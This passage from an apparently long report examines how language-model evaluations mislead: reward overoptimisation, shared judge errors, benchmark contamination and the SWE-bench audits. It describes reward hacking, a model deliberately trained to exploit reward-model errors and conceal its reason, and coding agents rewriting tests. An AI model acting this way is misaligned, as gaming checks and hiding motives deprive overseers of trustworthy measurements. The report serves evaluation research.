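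The model may not have become worse at law. Its starting accuracy of 0.500 is what guessing would achieve on balanced yes-or-no questions, so it had shown little legal ability that training could reduce. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. Because the proxy rewarded length beyond that limit, responses grew until they filled it, and the share containing a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The limit may have cut off many of the answers. Accuracy was 0.657 among the roughly 35 responses that still gave an answer, but that sample is too small to show that the model had kept its legal ability.

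The experiment shows that the damage can appear within the first tenth of training, where all three checkpoints fall. It does not show how often better evaluators fail, because it used one random seed and an obviously inadequate evaluator. Sahoo and Shenk had designed a second measure to detect the problem, but it failed as well. It was meant to flag responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, so it rose towards its maximum for nearly every response and no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

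### A model that learns about its evaluator

In these runs, training reinforced whatever habits happened to score well, so the model needed no knowledge of the evaluator. A model could also learn which mistakes its evaluator makes and exploit them in situations that training never covered.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an attempt to create such a model. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them, keeping the other five for testing.

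The model exploited errors that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit. Anthropic reports this as a general tendency to do whatever the model believes reward models rate highly. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents described them all as ways to get a high score. Habit could explain why a model trained to put chocolate in recipes also puts it in new ones, but not why it adopts an unrelated held-out behaviour. Anthropic's announcement gives no separate rates for the five held-out behaviours.

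This makes an evaluator harder to repair. If a reward model had these 52 errors, a developer could correct the 47 that showed up in training and still have a model that tends to exploit the other five. Testing on new prompts with the uncorrected reward model would hide the problem, because the exploits would receive high scores.

The researchers also trained the model not to admit why it behaved this way, and then asked four teams to find out. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access, failed. In the fastest investigation, one researcher took 90 minutes using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. Searching the training documents by meaning found the same evidence equally well. Unlike the search, the features could also be switched on and off, which showed that those representing reward-model errors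 caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic supplied the list of errors and trained the model to act on it, so the experiment shows that a model can acquire such an objective but doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one. Auditors of a real model might not find a small set of documents that explained the whole problem. Knowing what a grader rewards is different from evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, although a model could have both.

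### Judges that share the model's errors

A second judge reveals the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. In the invented example, the training judge measures a gain of 12 points on prompts from real use, while independent experts find 5. If a second judge shares 5 of the first one's 7 points of error, it will measure a gain of 10. The developer will see that the two judges agree to within 2 points and conclude that almost all of the 12-point gain is real, although the experts found less than half of it.

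Judges can share errors for several reasons. Two models from the same family may have learned from much the same text and ratings. The judge may also have helped produce the training data. For example, GPT-4o rated responses for OLMo 2's preference data, so a later evaluation by GPT-4o could favour a model that had learned to produce responses that GPT-4o rates highly, whether or not people prefer them. A rubric can carry the same bias if one model writes the criteria for training and also judges the result.

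In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe training on AI feedback as optimising towards one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. They add that when developers alternate between revising the judge and the trained model, both may end up with the same blind spots instead of losing them. These are arguments about how errors spread, and finding out how much error any two judges share requires measurement.

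Zhang and colleagues, in *Chasing the Tail*, deliberately used GPT-4.1 for both training and evaluation. GPT-4.1 wrote the training rubrics, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applied them, and GPT-4.1 then judged the trained model's responses against those of Qwen3-8B. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated one model's preferences as the truth so that differences between methods would not come from disagreement between the source of the training signal and the final judge. This is a good way to test how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences, but a win under these conditions does not show that people would prefer the responses.

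They therefore also used benchmarks whose criteria came from professionals. In the health experiments, their best method raised the win rate from 10.8% to 34.4% and the HealthBench score from 0.17 to 0.35. The same three methods ranked highest on both measures, but the order of the next three differed. Supervised fine-tuning beat RL with the initial rubrics by 4 points in GPT-4.1's comparisons, while the two were level on HealthBench. The shared judge's comparisons were reliable for identifying the best methods here, but less so for smaller differences.

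Using a judge from another company, as *Rubric Dropout* does, is a sensible precaution. It does not guarantee independence, because companies train on overlapping text and their models may give higher scores to the same kinds of layout and tone.

### Visible tests and hidden tests for code

Evaluator overfitting can also occur with code, even though a program either passes a test or fails it. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow. A test suite covers only some inputs and requirements, and RL rewards any program that passes, regardless of how it handles the rest.

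Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the reward depends on three visible tests. The tests use the lists [7], [3, 1, 2] and [9, 4, 6, 5, 8], whose medians are 7, 2 and 6. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle item passes all three tests, although it is wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle items. A program that stores the three answers and returns zero for any other list also passes. Both programs earn the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces all three programs equally.

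The developer keeps hidden tests out of training and out of the model's reach. Almost any hidden test would catch the program with the stored answers, but only a test with a list of even length would catch the other faulty program. If a program fails on one input in ten, it has a 35% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests, but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50. These figures hold only if the tests sample the whole range of inputs. If the same person wrote the visible and hidden tests and forgot about even-length lists both times, adding more tests like these would not help.

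Comparing the gain on visible tests with the gain on hidden tests shows how much of the improvement depended on the visible tests. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 70% on visible tests during training, but from 38% to 50% on hidden tests, then 18 of the 30 points did not carry over to the hidden tests. The model still improved by 12 points, and reporting only the visible gain would overstate that improvement by a factor of 2.5.

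Coding agents that can edit files may also be able to change the tests, and Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests among the known forms of reward hacking. Hidden tests must therefore run somewhere the agent cannot read or modify. Even then, they miss problems nobody has written a test for, such as a program using too much memory or being too hard for another engineer to maintain.

### Remedies and their limits

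The simplest remedy is to optimise less, and many developers add a KL penalty for this purpose. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping by keeping the model from moving as far from its starting point. At any given distance, it raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. This result may depend on the training settings. Stopping at the right moment also requires a gold score, because the proxy curve does not show where the gold score peaks.

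Training the reward model on more preference data improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the proxy-and-gold design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 128 new prompts. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. By their theory, the KL divergence that a proxy can safely support is proportional to log M, so the same increase in data would allow about twice the divergence.

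The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as that formula, while faster-growing curves fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training one, and their labels came from the gold model rather than from people.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refresh the reward model, so that it learns about the responses the model now produces. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL formula implies if a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each:

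gold score = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Refreshing adds b·d·log k, where k is the number of stages, so four stages add twice as much as two, and sixteen add twice as much as four. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test it with repeated training. Refreshing does not change the loss from random noise, which is part of a. *Chasing the Tail* describes fresh human feedback as the standard remedy, but a costly and slow one.

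Another approach is to vary the proxy during training. Rubric Dropout ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion does not earn a reward every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score late in training by 2.0 points on medical prompts and 7.0 on science. On science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

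The medical gains may be no larger than the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. They repeated this form of dropout only with the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, where the late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Dropout also made little difference to the best score during training. For the 8-billion-parameter medical model, the peak was 31.5% with half the criteria dropped and 31.2% without dropout, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked almost as well.

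Finding that peak requires a second evaluator, which is usually more expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. Training against the stronger judge as well would leave fewer errors to exploit, but its score would then become the proxy, and the developer would need another judge to check it. Even if the developer uses the stronger judge only to choose a checkpoint, its score for that checkpoint will be somewhat too high.

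Human grading avoids errors that language-model judges share, but people make their own mistakes. Gao and colleagues excluded these from their experiment by treating the gold model's scores as correct. They recall an earlier system in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Similarly, a confident tone and tidy formatting can lead people who grade text by its appearance to approve a wrong answer. Human grades are more trustworthy when the graders know the subject and have the time and means to check the claims, but such grading is too expensive for more than a small sample of responses.

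## Benchmark answers the model had already seen

A model can answer a benchmark question correctly by remembering the answer instead of working it out, and even perfect grading would not detect this. Many public benchmarks have been online for years, often with solutions, so a model may have memorised some of the answers during pretraining. The reported gain from post-training is still accurate if those answers raise the scores before and after it equally, but it is too high if post-training makes the model better at recalling them.

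A newly pretrained model may score lower than it could because it can't yet handle the expected format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematics model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It answered 72.2% correctly when given the bare question, but only 50.6% when the question was wrapped in the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A developer who measures the starting score with the template, then trains the model to handle it, could report a gain of more than 21 points without teaching the model any mathematics. Some of those points would come from problems the model can solve and others from answers it has memorised, and separating the two requires a direct test of recall.

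### Questions with the end cut off

Wu and colleagues gave models only the first part of each question and had them continue the text. They measured how often a model reproduced the missing text word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the full question. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Given only the first 40% of the problem, which does not mention 2^24, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest correctly and answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question and answered it.

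The table gives the results, in percent, when the models saw the first 60% of each question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: text reproduced | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama 3.1 8B: text reproduced | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
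| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Qwen reproduced many questions from three older benchmarks and none from the two released in 2025. Age alone does not make a benchmark contaminated, since Qwen reproduced only one of the 272 questions in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

Qwen is better at mathematics than Llama, which is a rival explanation for its results. This difference makes the Llama base model a poor comparison for the answer columns. The base model solves only 1.6% of MATH-500 even from the full questions, so it could hardly have solved many from fragments. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison. It solves 43.6% from the full questions and 15.0% from the first 60% of each question. Some of that 15.0% may come from endings that are easy to guess, and some from Llama's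 memory of the benchmark.

Mathematical skill is a much weaker explanation for the reproduced text. Being good at mathematics does not help a model guess that a question is about 2^24. Skill also does not explain the difference between the two AIME competitions. Averaged over 16 sampled answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18.3% of the AIME 2024 problems when given the full text and 14.6% when given only the first 60%, so losing the end of the question made little difference. On AIME 2025, the same cut reduced its score from 6.9% to 0.8%. Each competition has only 30 problems, but if skill let the model fill in missing text, it should have done so in both years.

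A model that cannot complete benchmark questions from their opening words may still have trained on them. Wu and colleagues also tested the newer Qwen3 models, and the base version of Qwen3-8B reproduced 41% of the AMC questions from their first 60%. The post-trained version reproduced none, although it solved 49.4% of the full questions, compared with 42.2% for the base model. Post-training cannot change what data the model has already learned from. It probably changed how the model continues a fragment, and the model may still use what it memorised when it sees the whole question.

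It is therefore better to run the test on the pretrained model, which outsiders can do only if the developer releases it. The test also detects only text that the model can write out almost exactly. Statistical tests based on the probabilities a model assigns to a text are designed to detect weaker signs that the model has seen it.

### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

Several research groups had found that RL could raise Qwen's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO. In one run, each response had a 50% chance of earning a reward, regardless of its content. In another, a response earned a reward if it matched the most common wrong answer among the model's own attempts. Both runs noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while the instruction-tuned Llama gained little or got worse. Much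 of Qwen's gain only brought it up to the score it had already reached without the chat template.

Random rewards affect training because GRPO limits how far a single step can change a token's probability. Without that limit, their effects would cancel out on average, since they are as likely to discourage a response as to reinforce it. Suppose the limit is 20%. Averaged over random rewards, training then pushes a token's probability back up if it has fallen more than 20% below its old value, and back down if it has risen more than 20% above it. For a token that starts at 0.5, this happens below 0.4 and above 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 is never pushed back down, because its probability would have to rise above 1.02, and it can't exceed 1. Tokens that the model strongly favours therefore tend to become still more likely.

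On MATH-500, Qwen gave consistently high probabilities to the digits in its answers even before RL, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation. But a model can also give high probabilities because it can solve the problem, so the probabilities alone don't show which explanation is right.

To find out, they needed problems that no model could have seen. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the integers 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. They trained models on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each for validation. Exact answers often have many decimal places, so a pass-or-fail reward would almost never have paid out. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward was instead

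r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a small constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best reward that the untrained model had achieved in 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. With inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers over right ones, performance collapsed. Llama did not pass its own best of 16 even with correct rewards, so Qwen was the stronger model here too, but this was not enough to make random rewards work on new problems.

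The evidence does not fully support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the experiment rules out mathematical skill as the explanation, and that contamination produced the random-reward gains on MATH-500. Besides being new, RandomCalculation tests long, exact arithmetic instead of competition problems. The models were also much less confident in their digits on it, which by the argument above would make random rewards less effective even if memory played no part. The graded reward complicates the comparison too, because it can rise when estimates get closer, even if no more answers are right. For example, an answer of 8,500 earns 0.495 when the correct answer is 8,586. A stronger test would use random rewards on recent competition problems that resemble MATH-500. There is good evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that this memory accounts for most of the gain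 from random rewards.

A run with random rewards is a useful control. Suppose RL with correct rewards raises a benchmark score by 25 points, and the same training with random rewards raises it by 18. Only about 7 points then come from the rewards being correct. The other 18 need not all be recall, since the model also learns to use the chat template and finish answers properly, which users may value. But a developer could not cite those 18 points as evidence that the model had learned from its rewards. The control is more informative when run on several model families, because the Llama runs alone would have shown nothing unusual.

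### Equivalent questions that filters miss

Developers usually try to remove test questions from training data by searching for runs of words that appear in both. This catches copies but misses questions restated in different words. For example, a question about a florist who puts 12 stems in each of 6 buckets and gives away 50 has the same solution and answer as the earlier question about the baker's rolls, but the two share no long run of words.

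Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call the presence of equivalents of benchmark items in training data "soft" contamination. They looked for it in Olmo 3's training data, which AI2 publishes. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data used to fine-tune the instruction-following version, using text vectors to find the closest matches for each benchmark item. A language model then judged whether the matches were equivalent to the benchmark items.

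In CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, 77.5% of the items had at least one equivalent among their 100 closest matches. In MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, 100% did. At least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, appeared as exact copies in the RL data. Only MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, had no equivalents.

These counts depend on how thoroughly one searches and what one accepts as equivalent. Checking only the closest match would have lowered the CodeForces figure to 28.4%, so searching all the pretraining data would probably raise the reported figure. However, the judge also accepted texts that contained the test problem as one part or covered only part of it. MBPP exercises are so basic that any good collection of programming lessons would include equivalents of most of them. Whether that overlap counts as contamination or legitimate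 teaching depends on what the developer claims the score means.

AI2's own results give a rough idea of how much the ZebraLogic copies may have raised Olmo 3's score on that benchmark. The model scored 18% after SFT, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after RL. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference data, so they credit the first rise to better reasoning and suspect that the copies caused the second. But the second rise, 4.5 points, is small enough that ordinary RL could have produced it, and nobody has repeated that stage without the copies.

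To measure the effect directly, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark, with worked reasoning from a stronger model, then tested it on both halves. "Equivalents" in the table covers several kinds of rewriting, such as a new story with the same logical structure. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Training copies | Before training | Half with copies in training | Other half |
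|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | Equivalents | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Equivalents | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | Equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The MuSR result is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on held-out questions. The model improved by about 21 points on mysteries whose copies it had never seen, as much as on those whose copies it had seen, so it cannot have been recalling answers. But its score on True Detective, another set of detective puzzles, changed by no more than 1.5 points. A developer who tested only on a held-out half of MuSR would have wrongly concluded that the training generalised perfectly. In the invented example, this kind of overstatement corresponds to the 8-point drop from new prompts of the same kind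 to prompts from real use.

The other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. On MBPP, training on exact copies helped mainly with the copied exercises, while training on equivalents raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement in programming. The MBPP scores are noisy, though, and even a model trained on neither half of the benchmark scored about 6 points higher on one half than on the other. On ZebraLogic, training on equivalents hardly helped and in one version did harm.

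Training sets made up entirely of benchmark copies are unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR equivalents. They based the proportion on how often equivalents of MBPP exercises appeared in Olmo 3's data. That may be too high for harder benchmarks, and the data contained no equivalents of MuSR. The contaminated model scored 66.4% on the 125 mysteries with equivalents in training and 54.4% on the other 125, while a model trained only on ordinary examples scored 50.0% overall. The 16-point advantage on the first half is too large to be explained by chance, but the 4-point advantage on the second is about one standard error. With Qwen3-8B, the contaminated model did slightly worse on the second half than the model trained without equivalents. At realistic proportions, equivalents clearly help with the questions they match, but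 how much they help with the rest of the benchmark is uncertain.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that some developers aim to cover every common task in training, and that a model trained on something like each request may serve its users well. In that case soft contamination doesn't make the model less useful, but its score on familiar kinds of question is poor evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

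### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code, and it succeeds if its change passes tests it cannot see. After OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, developers began to report scores on it as standard when they released new models. However, the issues and the fixes that human programmers wrote for them are public.

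OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes a search for memorised fixes. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, human fix and tests for each problem, and let it question another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three of the models that GPT-5 questioned reproduced material from the benchmark:

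- GPT-5.2, given a problem's ID and part of one sentence about a missing username, named the right class and method. It also wrote the exact condition from the human fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5, given an ID and a summary of the issue, named the file and method, and quoted a code comment word for word along with the lines beneath it.
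- Gemini 3 Flash, given only an ID, reproduced details of the problem description and the corrected line of code, with its line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because the question gave the model very little information to work from. The Claude example is weaker than it looks, because the human fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted. Those lines were already in the project's public code, so a model could have learned them without seeing the fix.

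OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, so the examples show that contamination exists but not how much it adds to a score. A rough indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the information provided. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

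That problem is an example of a separate OpenAI finding about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution could lack. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description had left out. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty.

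Contamination helps a model more when the tests are flawed. If a test accepts only a function with a particular name, even a capable model will usually fail unless it has memorised that name from the human fix. As scores approach the maximum, more of the remaining points come from problems like these. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in which the same search had found fewer and milder cases of recall.

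OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months, this time because of faulty problems rather than memorised answers. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on an audit of the benchmark's 731 public problems, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the problems to be broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI settled on about 30%. Some of the faults helped the models. The engineers' most common complaint, which applied to 9.4% of the benchmark, was that tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

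### Anthropic's search for copied solutions

Anthropic kept SWE-bench Verified in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but checked whether memorised solutions could explain the model's improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A Claude model compared every solution with the human fix and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either check flagged even one attempt by any of the models, Anthropic marked the problem as possibly memorised.

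Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the marked problems, using every possible cut-off for the estimated probability. Claude Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of the earlier models at every cut-off on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks. At the main cut-off, which removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark, its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and adds that the model also gained on internal benchmarks that did not appear in any training data.

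This is good evidence that the new model is better than the old one, but it does not validate the 93.9% itself. A filter for copied code will miss cases where the model has memorised only the name of a parameter and writes the rest itself. As Anthropic put marked problems back in, the earlier models' pass rates also fell while Claude Mythos Preview's held steady, which Anthropic says is consistent with the new model having memorised some of the harder problems.

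OpenAI's audit gives another reason to doubt the figure. If 82 problems have serious flaws, a model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview must have solved at least 50 of the flawed ones. The scores alone don't show whether it remembered the fixes, whether it guessed what the tests required from the conventions in the surrounding code, or whether OpenAI's reviewers were too pessimistic about some of the problems.

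The same system card includes a simple recall test for BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Without web access or time to reason, the model should have answered few of the questions correctly, yet it got 24.0% right. In some long replies, it deduced the answer step by step. Among replies short enough to make that unlikely, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. With search tools the model scored 86.9%, so memory could account for part of that score but not most of it.

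### Rewritten and newly written questions

Evaluators don't need to detect recall if they change a question so that the remembered answer is wrong. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, after finding most of the question–answer pairs in its training data. Staff rewrote 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that had only memorised the old answers should do worse on the new versions.

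Claude Mythos Preview and models from Google and OpenAI all did slightly better on the rewritten items than on the originals. *Section 6*, an online guide to the system card, reads Claude Mythos Preview's scores from Anthropic's chart as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the rewritten items. With 100 items, that is a difference of about two questions. A large effect of memorisation is therefore unlikely, but an effect of a few points could go unnoticed, particularly if the rewritten items happened to be a little easier. Anthropic could not write equally difficult variants for another visual benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and left it out of the system card because many of its images were in the training data.

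Rewriting benchmark questions is a good way to detect stored answers, but it does little to reveal soft contamination. A rewritten question has the same subject, layout and method as the original, so a model that has practised on many similar questions keeps its advantage. The Olmo 3 model that improved by 21 points on unseen murder mysteries would have done equally well on rewritten ones.

Questions written after the model's training data ends offer more protection, though some may still closely resemble older material. GSM1k, a set of school word problems written in 2024 to match GSM8K, is an early example for language models. Competitions also provide new problems every year. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after the cut-off for Claude Mythos Preview's training data, so memorised answers to its six problems cannot explain why the model scored 97.6%, against 42.3%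 for Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

A lower score on new questions may only mean that they are harder, as with the new ImageNet images that Recht and colleagues collected. In results from Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had memorised some of the 2024 AIME problems, fell from 18.3% on that year's problems to 6.9% on the 2025 ones. Some of this drop is probably due to harder problems, because the instruction-tuned Llama also fell, from 5.4% to 0.4%, even though the Llama base model had reproduced none of the 2024 questions when given the first 60% of each.

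In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue and asked which files a programmer would need to change to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every such file for 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but for only 12% of the September 2025 issues in SWE-rebench, which adds new issues regularly. Naming every file is harder when a fix involves several, so the share of issues for which the model named at least one correct file is a fairer measure. The table gives that share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was and wasn't given a list of the project's files.

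| Source of the issues | Issue text only | Issue text and file list |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% |
| BeetleBox (five other Python projects) | 43.0% | 68.6% |

With the file list, the model did slightly better on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified, so those issues were not harder to match to files. Without the list, it did less than half as well on the January issues as on SWE-bench Verified, so its advantage on SWE-bench Verified must come largely from already knowing the file names. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably trained on the benchmark's problems. The models might instead have known the projects unusually well, since SWE-bench draws on only 12 of them, and that knowledge would help programmers who work on the same code.

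The difficulty of new questions matters less if the developer tests the model on them both before and after post-training, and compares gains between benchmarks instead of scores. If post-training raised the score on an old benchmark by 20 points and on a new one of the same kind by 12, the 8-point difference suggests that some of the gain on the old benchmark came from answers or question types the model had already seen. The earlier model's score on the new benchmark must not be close to zero or the maximum, because a test that is far too hard or too easy would show a small gain whatever the model had learned.

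## Statistical tests for membership in the training data

Developers can search their training data for benchmark questions, but outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a question. Membership tests are designed to detect weaker traces than the test with cut-off questions. They score each item using the model's probabilities or responses, and classify every item on one side of a threshold as training data. To check such a test, researchers need both items the model trained on (members) and items it didn't (non-members), so they use models whose training data is public or train models themselves.

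### Scoring a text by its probabilities

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the text has n tokens, and the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n]

A perplexity of 2.8 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 2.8 equally likely options. SFT raises the probability the model assigns to its training text, so a low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data.

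Min-K% averages the log probabilities of the k% of tokens that the model gave the lowest probabilities. A text the model hasn't seen usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, and training on the text raises them. A score closer to zero therefore suggests that the text was in the training data. The table compares two invented texts of ten tokens each, so with k set to 20, Min-K% uses two tokens from each text.

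| | Probability of the eight easier tokens | Probability of the two hardest tokens | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.5 each | 0.1 each | 2.8 | −2.3 |
| Text B | 0.8 each | 0.015 each | 2.8 | −4.2 |

Perplexity does not distinguish the two texts. With a Min-K% threshold of −3, the test would classify text A as training data and text B as new.

Text A might instead be a new text made up of common phrases, and several tests are designed to correct for this. Min-K%++ compares each token's log-probability with the average and spread over all the tokens the model could have produced at that point. Zlib divides the log-perplexity by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text is easy both to predict and to compress. Reference-based tests subtract the score that a second model gives the same text.

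### Error rates when contamination is rare

Researchers usually report a test's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing tests because it needs no threshold, but it does not show how many of the examples a test flags as members would be non-members.

The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative for that purpose. The researcher sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags, say, 5% of known non-members, then measures the share of members it flags. Random guessing would flag 5% of members. In *WildTrace*, by Zhang and colleagues, the best method flagged 8.1% on average.

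Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data. A test that flags about 8% of members (questions in the training data) and 5% of non-members would flag one or two of the 20 and 49 of the other 980, so about 97% of the flagged questions would be false positives. Even a test that flagged half of the members, with the same false positive rate, would flag 10 members and 49 non-members. Studies usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes a much higher share of flags correct. On such a set, about 62% of the first test's flags would be correct.

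### What reinforcement learning leaves to detect

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why these tests should struggle with RL data. Pretraining and SFT make the training text more probable, and perplexity and Min-K% measure that effect. RL reinforces responses that the model wrote itself rather than a reference text, and an outsider doesn't have those responses.

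RL does tend to narrow the ways in which a model answers, and the detection method that Tao and colleagues propose, Self-Critique, looks for this narrowing. Its signal is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token, and about 1.39 when it splits the probability equally among four.

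The tester has the model answer a question, always taking the most probable token, and records the entropy at each step. The tester then shows the model its own answer, requests a different solution and records the entropies again. If RL has trained the model to follow one path on this question, the second sequence of entropies should resemble the first. To compute the score, the tester pads the shorter sequence with zeros, takes the cosine similarity of the two sequences and multiplies it by the ratio of the shorter original length to the longer. If the similarity is 0.8 and the responses are 300 and 400 tokens long, the score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6.

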